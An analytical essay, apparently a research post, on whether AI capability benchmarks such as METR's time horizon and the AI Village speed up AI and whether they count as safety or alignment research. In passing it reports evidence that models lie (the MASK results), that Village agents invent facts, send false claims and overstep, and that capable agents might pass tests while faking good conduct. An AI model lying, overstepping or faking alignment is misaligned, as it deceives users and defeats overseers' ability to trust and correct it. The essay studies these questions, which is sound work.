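| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first instincts were less favourable. Sixteen liked the idea immediately, while 11 felt torn or found it complicated, so at least some of the torn respondents came to view it positively after thinking about it. Twenty-five of the 30 rated the independence of their views at 4 or 5 out of 5.

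The published comments show that people who gave similar answers could have different opinions. Kokotajlo was positive, but thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. Jonathan Uesato, also positive, was more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, which he thought focused more on safety and did less to advance AI in general. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, provided the money didn't fund research on frontier agents. He thought spending $5 million to train frontier models in many game environments seemed bad, but training runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine.

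The survey answers Cotra's original question fairly well. Among the people she asked, she clearly wasn't alone in her optimism. Only one respondent leaned against the plan, and even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed it, 25 of the 47 (53%) would still have been in favour.

Whether she asked the right people is less clear. Cotra worked for the funder and chose the sample herself. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy researchers and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and invited respondents to suggest others. But everyone on the list had chosen to work on AI risk, and many such people depend on funders like Open Philanthropy. A commenter thought an independent party should have designed and run the survey, since it wasn't anonymous and the request began "I want to launch". Some respondents also had their own interests in AI development, such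 as Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

"Positive" was also a weaker answer than it sounds. Cotra defined it as being about as confident as the respondent ever gets on debated questions of AI strategy. Under her instructions, someone who never goes much above 55% on such questions could choose the most confident answer at 55%. The survey therefore shows broad agreement about the direction of the effect, but gives little indication of how sure people were or how large they thought the effect would be.

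The survey's main weakness is that its 30 respondents didn't form their opinions independently. They had read many of the same arguments, and if those arguments were wrong, most of the respondents would be wrong too. They also answered in 2023, before developers trained agents heavily with reinforcement learning on long tasks. The survey was about two calls for research, so it is only indirect evidence about a project like the AI Village.

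### Opinion since 2023

Later surveys have mostly covered related questions. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people who were about to attend a 2026 meeting on existential risk estimated the risk and said where the field should put its resources. The survey didn't cover whether evaluations speed up AI. The respondents' median estimate was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Attendees who wrote memos for the meeting broadly agreed that current evaluation practices are necessary but insufficient. One commenter criticised the sample, estimating that the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

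*Community polls on alignment controversies II* includes a statement that benchmarks will become useless, but the statement is mainly about safety and alignment benchmarks, and whether their results will still be evidence of how models behave elsewhere. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers don't see capabilities research and alignment research as mutually exclusive. Someone can agree with that and still think a particular benchmark does more harm than good.

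Informal opinion seems to have become more sceptical. *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Guthmann, 2026) lists arguments on both sides, including one that had received little attention: benchmarks could help verify what each side's systems can do, which an international treaty on AI would require. The replies were mostly negative. Michael Dickens thought the people with power ignored dangerous results, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had released models that the companies said might have crossed important thresholds. Nick Laing found the question incredibly hard but guessed that benchmarking does net harm, since he thought it was worthwhile only if it led to a slowdown or a change of policy.

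Dickens and Laing wrote in February 2026, before OpenAI limited access to Astra later that year. Those limits show that companies don't always ignore such results, but they give little support to public benchmarks because the decisive tests were private. Two forum comments are also too few to show that opinion across the field has changed.

A more telling change of mind appears in *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks. The writer is "less proud" of that work than before and thinks METR's time-horizon chart has probably increased existential risk. As examples of how the chart has been used, the essay cites Sequoia's advice to founders, an article in The Atlantic that treats the chart as evidence against an AI bubble, and a New York Times article that found both techno-optimists and safety advocates using it. The essay concludes that the chart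 helps companies and investors more than the public, though the chart may also help governments.

The essay then compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore, a chip-company founder, said in 2000 that the law had become partly self-fulfilling because companies invested enough to keep up with the curve. The essay argues that the time-horizon chart also causes the progress it predicts, even if nobody trains on METR's tasks.

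One reply is that METR published the chart in March 2025, too late to influence any of the models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This shows that the trend began without the chart, but the chart could have affected later models. If developers were only trying to keep up with the published curve, time horizons should have kept doubling about every seven months, but David Rein of METR guesses that they now double about every four. Developers evidently had stronger reasons to hurry, although the chart may have added to the pressure.

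### How to measure the effect

Better evidence could come from an experiment with public and withheld tasks. An evaluator would write a large set of tasks, choose half of them at random to publish, and keep the rest secret. A year later, it would run new models on both halves. The effect of publication on scores is

D = (P₁ − P₀) − (W₁ − W₀)

where *P* is the score on the public tasks, *W* the score on the withheld ones, and 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the year. If public scores rise from 30% to 70% and withheld scores from 30% to 60%, *D* is 10 points. Scores on the withheld tasks rose 2.5 points a month, so publication was worth about four months of progress on these tasks. That isn't four months of progress in AI generally.

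*D* can overstate or understate the effect of publication on capabilities. If models memorise the public tasks, *D* will be large even though nobody's agent has improved. *D* will be small, despite a large effect, if developers train on tasks resembling the public ones and the skill carries over to the withheld half.

Randomising whole kinds of work would be better. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, and an evaluator with a similar set could publish the tasks for 22 occupations chosen at random and withhold the tasks for the other 22. To keep memorisation out of the result, it would compare progress on fresh tasks from all 44. If progress varied between occupations with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 3 points, giving the experiment an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 8 points. Skills could still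 carry over from one occupation to another, but less than between two halves of the same test.

Evaluators could also study existing benchmarks. Models older than a benchmark can't have learned from it, so testing them on it shows how fast the ability was improving before the benchmark's release. Evaluators would then check whether the ability improved faster in models developed after the release, and whether its progress sped up more than that of similar abilities that no popular benchmark covered.

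A rise in scores after a benchmark's release may not be due to the benchmark. People often build benchmarks around abilities that models are about to gain, so scores would have risen anyway. Comparing many benchmarks would help, provided that the study includes forgotten ones as well as popular ones, which may have become popular because the abilities they test were already attracting investment.

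Developers' own records would be the most direct evidence. They could show when a company first tested an ability in-house, whether it ordered similar training tasks soon after a public benchmark came out, and which scores its staff consulted when choosing between model versions. If the in-house test came a year before the public one, substitution was probably high. Companies keep much of this secret and have a reason to deny training towards a public test. But METR's review of Anthropic shows that a company will sometimes let outsiders see private scores and interview its researchers, and a future review could include these questions.

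Measuring the benefits would require similar evidence about officials. A participant in the thread on capabilities benchmarks proposed asking politicians and their staff which hypothetical result would change their minds. Another participant doubted that they could predict this well. An evaluator could instead write down, before publishing, who it expects to act on the result and how, then ask those people a year later what they would have relied on without the result. Their answers would give at least a rough idea of *t*.

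## Whether the work should be called alignment or safety research

Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that the "AI safety ecosystem" fund the AI Village at $4 million a year. Gabriel Alfour replied that 4% of *alignment* spending was far too much. The two terms mean different things, and the Village fits "safety" much better than "alignment".

### What the two words cover

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, universities, governments and civil society. It gives a common definition of alignment: making an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Because scientists don't yet know what goals, if any, today's models have, most alignment research in practice deals only with behaviour and tries to ensure that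 AI "behaves as intended".

Safety research is broader than alignment research. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) defines it as work "dedicated to preventing or mitigating harms from AI systems". The Singapore agenda covers only technical research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful".

Much of this work has nothing to do with giving a model the right goals. The Singapore agenda includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon whatever AI the buyer had used. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build an aligned model. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access, which can limit the harm even if the model is misaligned. Someone who works only on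 the second is doing safety research in case alignment fails.

Alignment doesn't guarantee safety. A model that does exactly what a criminal operator intends is aligned but dangerous. So a capability test may well not be alignment research, but it could still be safety research.

### How institutions classify capability tests

The four parts of the Singapore agenda are risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. Capability evaluation belongs to risk assessment, which is meant to establish how severe and how likely a harm is. Alignment comes mainly under development. The agenda cites METR's time horizon and SWE-bench as examples of benchmarks, but a citation in a safety agenda doesn't make every coding test safety research. In the same passage, the agenda criticizes developers and researchers for continually introducing, gaming and saturating new benchmarks.

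Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction. It puts the search for dangerous capabilities under misuse, because the aim is to keep those capabilities away from people who would abuse them, and it puts building an aligned model under misalignment. Its classification isn't fully independent of the Singapore agenda's, because the first edition of that agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drew on the research agendas of several developers, including Google DeepMind.

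The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes what AI can do in its opening chapter and then turns to risks and risk management, so capability results serve as background for judging the risks. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists model evaluations and dangerous capability thresholds among the practical ways to reduce serious failures.

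Evidence from funders and surveys supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Open Philanthropy excluded tests of alignment from its 2023 call for agent benchmarks, but it funded the benchmarks out of concern about AI risk. Participants at the 2026 meeting of AI safety leaders treated evaluations as a necessary part of the field but insufficient on their own.

Yu and colleagues define safety benchmarks more strictly, as tests that assess how much harm a model could do, whereas capability benchmarks describe how well it performs. GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on any test of knowledge, but may do worse on a safety test because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 couldn't. By this standard, METR's time horizon isn't itself a safety benchmark, but people can use it in a safety assessment once they have explained what a model with a given horizon could do and who would be hurt.

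These sources agree that testing capabilities isn't alignment research, but they disagree about whether a capability score is itself safety work or only something that safety work can use.

### Four tests for the label

People who argue about the label tend to rely on one of four tests, often without saying which.

Some people classify research by the researcher's aim. METR measures agents because it worries that AI could take over AI research, so by this test its work is safety research. But anyone can state a good aim. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues complain that work by safety teams or famous safety researchers is called safety research by default, even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capabilities paper. Grant applicants also have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work.

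Others classify research by the question it answers. On this view, a study of whether models lie is safety research even if its author only wanted a publication. Outsiders can check the classification by reading the study. But two groups that run the same coding test would get the same label, even if one wants to warn the public and the other wants to sell a product.

A third group would classify the work by its actual effect on risk. That effect matters most for deciding what to fund, but it is a poor basis for the label because nobody knows it when the work begins, and often not afterwards either. The criterion is also too broad, since it would include a recession that reduced risk by cutting investment in AI.

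Ren and colleagues prefer the fourth test, whether the work helps safety more than it helps capabilities, which they call *differential safety progress*. A new training method that makes a model better at everything, including refusing dangerous requests, fails this test because developers would have wanted it anyway. A method passes if it makes the model harder to trick and leaves its other abilities alone. Applying the test requires measuring safety separately from capability, and Ren and colleagues investigated whether existing safety benchmarks do that.

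### The Safetywashing study

"Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety. A developer could do this without lying if its models' scores on safety benchmarks rose whenever the models became more capable.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, such as school maths problems and exam questions. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' scores across the benchmarks.

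Next they ranked the models by capability and by their result on each safety benchmark, with the safest model at the top, and compared the two rankings. For *n* models without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The two ranks differ by one for four of the models, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 0.8, or 80%. If the safety ranking were exactly reversed, ρ would be −100%.

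Some of their results for chat models were:

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It doesn't repeat popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
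| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the top three safety benchmarks in the table tracked general capability more closely than capability benchmarks typically tracked each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability.

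"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" recommends that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that designers look for safety properties that don't improve just because models become more capable. It also calls on developers to stop claiming safety progress unless safety has improved more than capability.

This is good advice, but one of their broader conclusions goes too far. They call alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research, partly because alignment benchmarks correlate strongly with capability. But the two alignment benchmarks they used, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, measure which answers people or other models prefer, and people prefer competent answers. The high correlation shows that these are poor tests of alignment. It doesn't show whether a better test would find that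 smarter models are also better aligned.

The correlations also depend on which models are compared. Researchers found that larger models did worse on TruthfulQA because they picked up more misconceptions from their training data, but even larger models later reversed the trend. A benchmark could therefore have passed the fourth test one year and failed it a few years later with the same questions.

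### Later work on the same problem

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a larger study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but many safety benchmarks didn't. Results on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, meaning that more capable models did worse.

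One of their examples of a benchmark that can end up measuring the wrong thing is BBQ, which is meant to measure bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The passage doesn't include that information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks.

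Refusal tests did better. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and separate benchmarks for each clearly showed this trade-off.

Desai and colleagues warn against reading too much into weak correlations, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated faults. They also didn't control for general ability, which may affect scores on many benchmarks at once. Even so, their results support the main lesson of *Safetywashing*, that a benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures.

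More capable agents may often be less safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that on several benchmarks, more capable agents were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. This evidence is preliminary and comes from the benchmarks' own creators. If it holds up, capability scores can help estimate how dangerous an agent is, but they cannot replace direct tests of its behaviour.

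*Frontier Lag* (2026) borrows the approach of *Safetywashing* to check claims about capabilities. It audits academic papers that may mislead readers about what AI can currently do, for instance by reporting results from an old model such as GPT-3.5. Groups like METR help correct this by testing new models soon after release.

### What a high correlation means for an open capability test

METR's time horizon would almost certainly correlate very strongly with general capability. METR wants that correlation, and a low one would suggest that the measurement had gone wrong. A strong correlation is a problem for TruthfulQA because people use that benchmark as evidence of something other than capability.

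It would be safetywashing to call a model safer because its time horizon had doubled, but not to say that it can now do longer tasks and may need stronger safeguards.

WMDP, the benchmark at the bottom of the table, asks questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It is a capability test, but a wrong answer counts as safe, so its scores have a strongly negative correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues don't regard it as prone to safetywashing. If METR ranked models by how *short* their horizons were, its correlation would turn negative too, although the research would be the same. The correlation can therefore show whether a score is a misleading measure of safety, but not whether measuring a capability is safety research.

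It's more useful to ask what happens if a developer trains hard to get the safe score. On WMDP, which tests a dangerous speciality, that training may remove dangerous knowledge from the model. But the "safe" score on a coding test is a low one, which no developer wants because coding is a general skill that customers pay for, so any training will push the score up.

### Applying the four tests

An honesty benchmark makes a good comparison with the three capability tests. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate lying from being wrong. Several of them had also worked on *Safetywashing*.

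Each MASK question concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The evaluators ask the model about it neutrally, several times, to find out what it believes. They also give it a task in which it would be convenient to say something else. The model has lied if it contradicts its belief, but if it repeats a false belief it holds, it is honest though inaccurate.

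The evaluators tested 30 models, and none was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27%. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

Part of that drop in honesty may come from the scoring. MASK doesn't count evasive answers as lies, or answers where the model has no consistent belief. A weak model with little knowledge has fewer beliefs to contradict, so it can look more honest than it is. The result is still good evidence that a high score on general knowledge doesn't imply honesty.

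The four tests give these results:

| Work | Aim | Content | Actual effect | Helps safety more than capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Safety | Part capability, part propensity | Unmeasured | Probably |
| METR's time horizon | Safety | Capability | Disputed | Unclear |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mixed | Capability | Probably some acceleration | Probably not |
| MASK | Safety | Propensity | Unmeasured | Probably |

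The Village and MASK get "probably" for different reasons. Developers can't easily train on the Village. Training on MASK might make a model more honest, but it might also teach the model to pass MASK while still lying elsewhere. The benchmark's creators keep 500 of their 1,500 questions private to detect this, but a model that learned to recognise that type of question could pass the private ones too.

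The tests of aim, content and effect give the most conflicting results for METR's time horizon. It is clearly meant to serve safety, but it clearly measures capability. Its effect depends on whether officials or investors made more use of the chart, which nobody has established. Someone who says the time horizon is "obviously" safety research, or obviously isn't, has probably applied only one of the tests.

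A good aim isn't enough to make a benchmark safety research. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified partly for safety purposes, but companies also used it to promote their models.

Judged by content, the Village has the strongest claim to be called safety research, because its logs show agents inventing facts and sending false claims as well as succeeding or failing. It may also help find risks that most safety benchmarks don't look for. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 tested only for risks already well understood, and just two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. Kokotajlo argues in *My pitch for the AI Village* that the Village is more likely to turn up surprises, since nobody breaks the goal into parts for the agents and they can recruit people to help. But those two benchmarks show that researchers can also look for surprises with tests that are easier to repeat.

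Content seems the best of the four tests for choosing a label, with aim added where the content could serve either purpose. Both are known when the work starts, and outsiders can check at least the content. By these tests, MASK is alignment research because it measures whether a model behaves as it should. The Village and the time horizon are safety research but mostly not alignment research. SWE-bench is capabilities research that safety researchers sometimes use. The other two tests should decide whether any of this work deserves funding.

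### Steiner's question

The forum commenter Charlie Steiner found it easier to see how capability benchmarks help developers than how they help legislators. He wanted someone who considers such benchmarks safety work to explain the basic idea. He wondered whether they were instead meant for "SWAT teams" deciding when to break into a data centre and turn off the power.

The best answer had more to do with legislators. Any law that restricts AI above some level of ability has to define that level. The respondent also thought that most policymakers don't yet believe AI will be a big deal, and that they would want much stricter rules if they did. They might still agree now to a rule that takes effect only if AI reaches a certain test score. Meanwhile, people who expect rapid progress can predict the scores and build a track record.

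This explains why a *good* capability benchmark could be safety work, but the standard is fairly high, and most coding leaderboards fall far short of it. The score has to correspond to something a law could sensibly refer to, and someone has to be willing to write that law.

Another respondent suggested that testing AI on machine-learning research would also show when it can take over much of the work on safety. That would help safety researchers plan, but only if skill at ordinary research carries over to safety research. GPT-6 Astra's weaker results on tasks framed as safety work are a reason to doubt that it does.

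Someone who had worked on WMDP said they were hesitant even about tests of dangerous capabilities. Steiner replied that he wasn't confused about those. With bioweapons, he said, the companies' interests match everyone else's, and much of the benefit comes from companies using the test to improve their products. He was puzzled mainly by benchmarks of machine learning, software engineering and research, which developers want to do well on for their own reasons.

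One participant reported a less friendly answer from Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture: AI companies use scientists who make evaluations much as cigarette companies used cancer researchers, to create confusion and put off an unwelcome conclusion. The comparison annoyed another participant, because the evidence that smoking causes cancer was far stronger than the evidence for AI risk. But Leahy's point can hold even if the evidence isn't equally strong, as long as companies use evaluations as a reason to delay. No one in the thread gave an example of a company doing so.

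One defender of capability benchmarks thought that they were useful for safety and hardly sped up AI, but that building them was probably not the most effective way to do safety work. Whether a project is safety research is a separate question from whether it is a good use of a safety researcher's time, though the two are often confused.

### Money, careers and trust

The label matters because people act on it. Donors set money aside for alignment, graduates use the label to choose jobs, and readers trust a test more when it is labeled "safety".

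The first commenter to object to Kokotajlo's pitch thought $4 million a year was a lot for "essentially a good capabilities benchmark". The commenter would rather have given the money to LessWrong, or found ten people to write alignment benchmarks such as MASK.

Kokotajlo replied that he had in mind a community that spends around $100 million a year. He had also given money to LessWrong and to what he called more traditional alignment research. He thought MASK was less valuable than the Village because it didn't help with the hard part of alignment. A very capable AI may know every rule it is supposed to follow and pass every test. The hard part is finding out whether it is really virtuous or only faking, and whether its virtue would survive in new circumstances.

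That criticism of MASK is fair, but it also applies to the Village, since an agent that can recognise a test can presumably also recognise a public livestream. The Village gives agents more time and freedom to slip up, which helps expose careless agents much more than patient ones.

Alfour set a stricter standard. He wanted a high threshold for any project that isn't working fully on the core problems, which he said included alignment ("as opposed to evals"), awareness of extinction risk and campaigning for a pause. He would spend perhaps 10% to 15% of the budget on tools for coordination, such as LessWrong and organisations that redistribute grant money. Kokotajlo asked whether Alfour would say the same about METR, which Kokotajlo thinks builds the most important benchmarks of progress towards AGI. Kokotajlo expected to learn about as much from the Village over the next few years as from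 METR, but admitted that he was biased and might have been distracted from doing the obvious things.

METR and the Village share an aim, and neither mainly does alignment research, so to be consistent, anyone who rejects the Village for that reason should reject METR too. Alfour's standard would also rule out METR, unless METR's work counted as raising awareness of extinction risk. But the comparison doesn't show that the two deserve similar funding, because that depends on how much people learn from each. Kokotajlo's estimate of this was a personal expectation.

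The 4% figure is uncertain because it is one guess divided by another, and it also depends on whether the work is called alignment or safety research. Suppose, for illustration, that $40 million of the $100 million goes to alignment in the narrow sense and $60 million to other safety work. Then $4 million is 4% of the total, 10% of the alignment money and about 7% of the rest. Alfour's objection seems strongest if the Village competes with alignment researchers for the same money, and weaker if funders have a separate budget for evaluations.

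The practical disagreement was also smaller than the headline figure implied. Kokotajlo said he would probably start giving to other things once the Village had about $400,000 a year for computing, or 0.4% of his guess at the total. At the time, the Village team expected a grant from Open Philanthropy that would support its three staff and include $50,000 for computing. The team had also received $100,000 from the Foresight Institute and $20,000 from another fund.

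The objection depends on how much of the field's money or staff already went to evaluations, but none of them gave a figure. As a rough guide, Open Philanthropy's $25 million for benchmarks equals a quarter of Kokotajlo's guess for one year's spending, though the grants may have covered several years. If evaluations already get that much, an extra million for alignment may well do more good. But that would be an argument against evaluations in general, of which the Village is a small part.

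The commenter who brought up ImageNet wanted capability evaluations to "admit themselves to not be alignment" and to stop branding themselves as alignment, which evaluators could do without giving anything up. The commenter did not accept the defence that other groups already used the same branding.

The demand for accurate labels is reasonable, and the evaluators have largely met it. Kokotajlo pitched the Village as a qualitative benchmark of capabilities and propensities. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which may be why people associate it with alignment, but its current name refers only to evaluation and threats. The alignment label is more likely to mislead when other people apply it, for example if a donor counts all of METR's budget as alignment spending.

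A graduate can make the same mistake. Someone who joins an evaluation team to work on alignment may spend a year writing coding tasks and paying programmers to time themselves. That may be a good use of the year, but they should know what the job involves before they accept it.

Developers can do more damage by misusing the word "safety", because the public relies on their claims. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting, as a safety result, a part of the BBQ bias benchmark that its creators had included only for comparison. Desai and colleagues find that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so a reader could easily mistake better reasoning for less bias.

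### Other names

"Capability measurement" is the most accurate name for METR's time horizon. The name doesn't imply a safety benefit, so nobody can accuse METR of safetywashing for using it. It fits the Village less well because it doesn't cover the agents' lying and overstepping, which are among the most useful things in the logs.

Calling this work "monitoring" would cause confusion, because in safety research the word usually means watching a system in use so that someone can step in. The Singapore agenda classifies monitoring as part of control. Neither METR's chart nor the Village protects anyone from an agent already at work in a company.

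METR and the Village both study agents rather than laws or institutions, so "governance research" describes one use of their results. The term fits a paper on how to write a capability threshold into law, but not the test that measures whether an agent has reached it.

The Singapore agenda's category "risk assessment" comes closest to explaining why safety groups do this work. But a risk assessment has to cover how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and a score alone doesn't show either. OpenAI's investigation of Astra's cyber abilities counts as risk assessment because it linked what the model could do to a specific danger and to restrictions on access. A time horizon of 16 hours would need the same kind of link to count.

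"Agent evaluation" is plain and covers both capabilities and propensities, so it suits the Village best. An evaluator who wants safety funding can use that name and explain in a sentence who is supposed to act on the results.
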